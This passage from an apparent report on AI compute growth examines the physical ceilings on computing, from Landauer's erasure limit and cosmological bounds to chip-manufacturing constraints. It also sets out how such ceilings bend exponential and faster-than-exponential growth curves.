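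A more general limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules, more than 100 million times the minimum for one bit. If each operation had to erase only one bit, efficiency could grow 1.43-fold a year from the H100's level for 52 years before reaching the limit. If each had to erase a hundred bits, which is more realistic for multiplication, it could grow at that rate for 39 years.

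Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backward, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips, and such machines save energy only if they run slowly. The limit is lower for colder computers, but cooling them takes energy.

The most distant limit comes from cosmology. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) considered a civilization that collects as much energy as it can from a universe whose expansion is speeding up. Distant galaxies eventually recede out of reach, so the available energy is finite, and so is the information that anyone can process with it. Krauss and Starkman put the maximum at about 10^120 bits and concluded that Moore's law could continue for no more than 600 years.

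The AI chips sold by January 2026 could perform about 10^30 operations in a year. A further 10^90-fold increase would take about 230 years at 2.5-fold a year, or 480 years at 1.53-fold. Growth would have to slow much earlier, because the cosmic limit includes energy from galaxies billions of light-years away, and nothing launched from Earth can travel more than 480 light-years in 480 years. Even with expansion at the speed of light, the volume of space within reach would grow only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes.

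### How a ceiling bends each kind of growth

A fixed ceiling turns exponential growth into an S-curve, but the slowdown is hard to detect early on. Under the logistic equation, a quantity that starts out growing 2.5-fold a year is still growing almost 2.3-fold a year when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Growth drops to about 1.6-fold a year at the halfway point, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes less than five years.

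A higher ceiling lets growth continue for longer, but how much longer depends on the kind of growth. The next table uses the three example curves from the start of the report, which all double in their first ten years. It gives the year each would reach a ceiling 1,000 times or a million times its starting level if nothing slowed it first.

| Kind of growth | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
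|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 199 |
| Double-exponential | 35 | 44 |
| Finite-time | 19.98 | 19.99998 |

A thousandfold higher ceiling on computing power allows another century of exponential growth, but only about another week of growth toward a singularity. In the second case, the ceiling determines how much computing power is reached but has almost no effect on when growth ends.

An equation that gives infinity can therefore still describe a large and sudden increase if the ceiling is high enough. On today's figures, the ceiling is high. If CMOS chips became 200 times as efficient and AI used as much electricity as the whole world generates now, computing power would be about 23,000 times its level at the start of 2026. Reaching that level would take 11 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, or 23 years at 1.53-fold.

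### Whether new technologies move the ceiling

Engineers have predicted the end of progress in chips many times, and new technology has usually proved them wrong. In the 1980s, many expected that lithography with ordinary light could not print features much smaller than 1,000 nanometers. With shorter wavelengths and better lenses, chip makers eventually printed features of about 40 nanometers. Then they moved to EUV light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth as long. Moore argued in 2003 that no exponential growth lasts forever, but that engineers can delay its end.

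Other limits have held. Desktop processors reached a clock speed of 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the fastest ran at only about 6 gigahertz twenty years later. Price-performance kept improving despite this limit. New technologies can also take decades to develop. Research on EUV lithography began in the 1980s, but factories did not use it for mass production until 2019.

Building chips upward may do little to lower costs. Makers of flash memory already stack more than a hundred layers of storage cells, but in processors each new layer of transistors needs roughly as many manufacturing steps as the first, so doubling the layers roughly doubles the work. Each extra step is also another chance to ruin the chip. If that chance is 1% per step, about 90% of chips survive ten steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives a thousand.

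New technology would also have to arrive faster than it has in the past. Growth of 2.5-fold a year could continue only if the physical ceiling rose a thousandfold every seven and a half years. Between 1945 and 2006, price-performance took about twice as long to improve a thousandfold.
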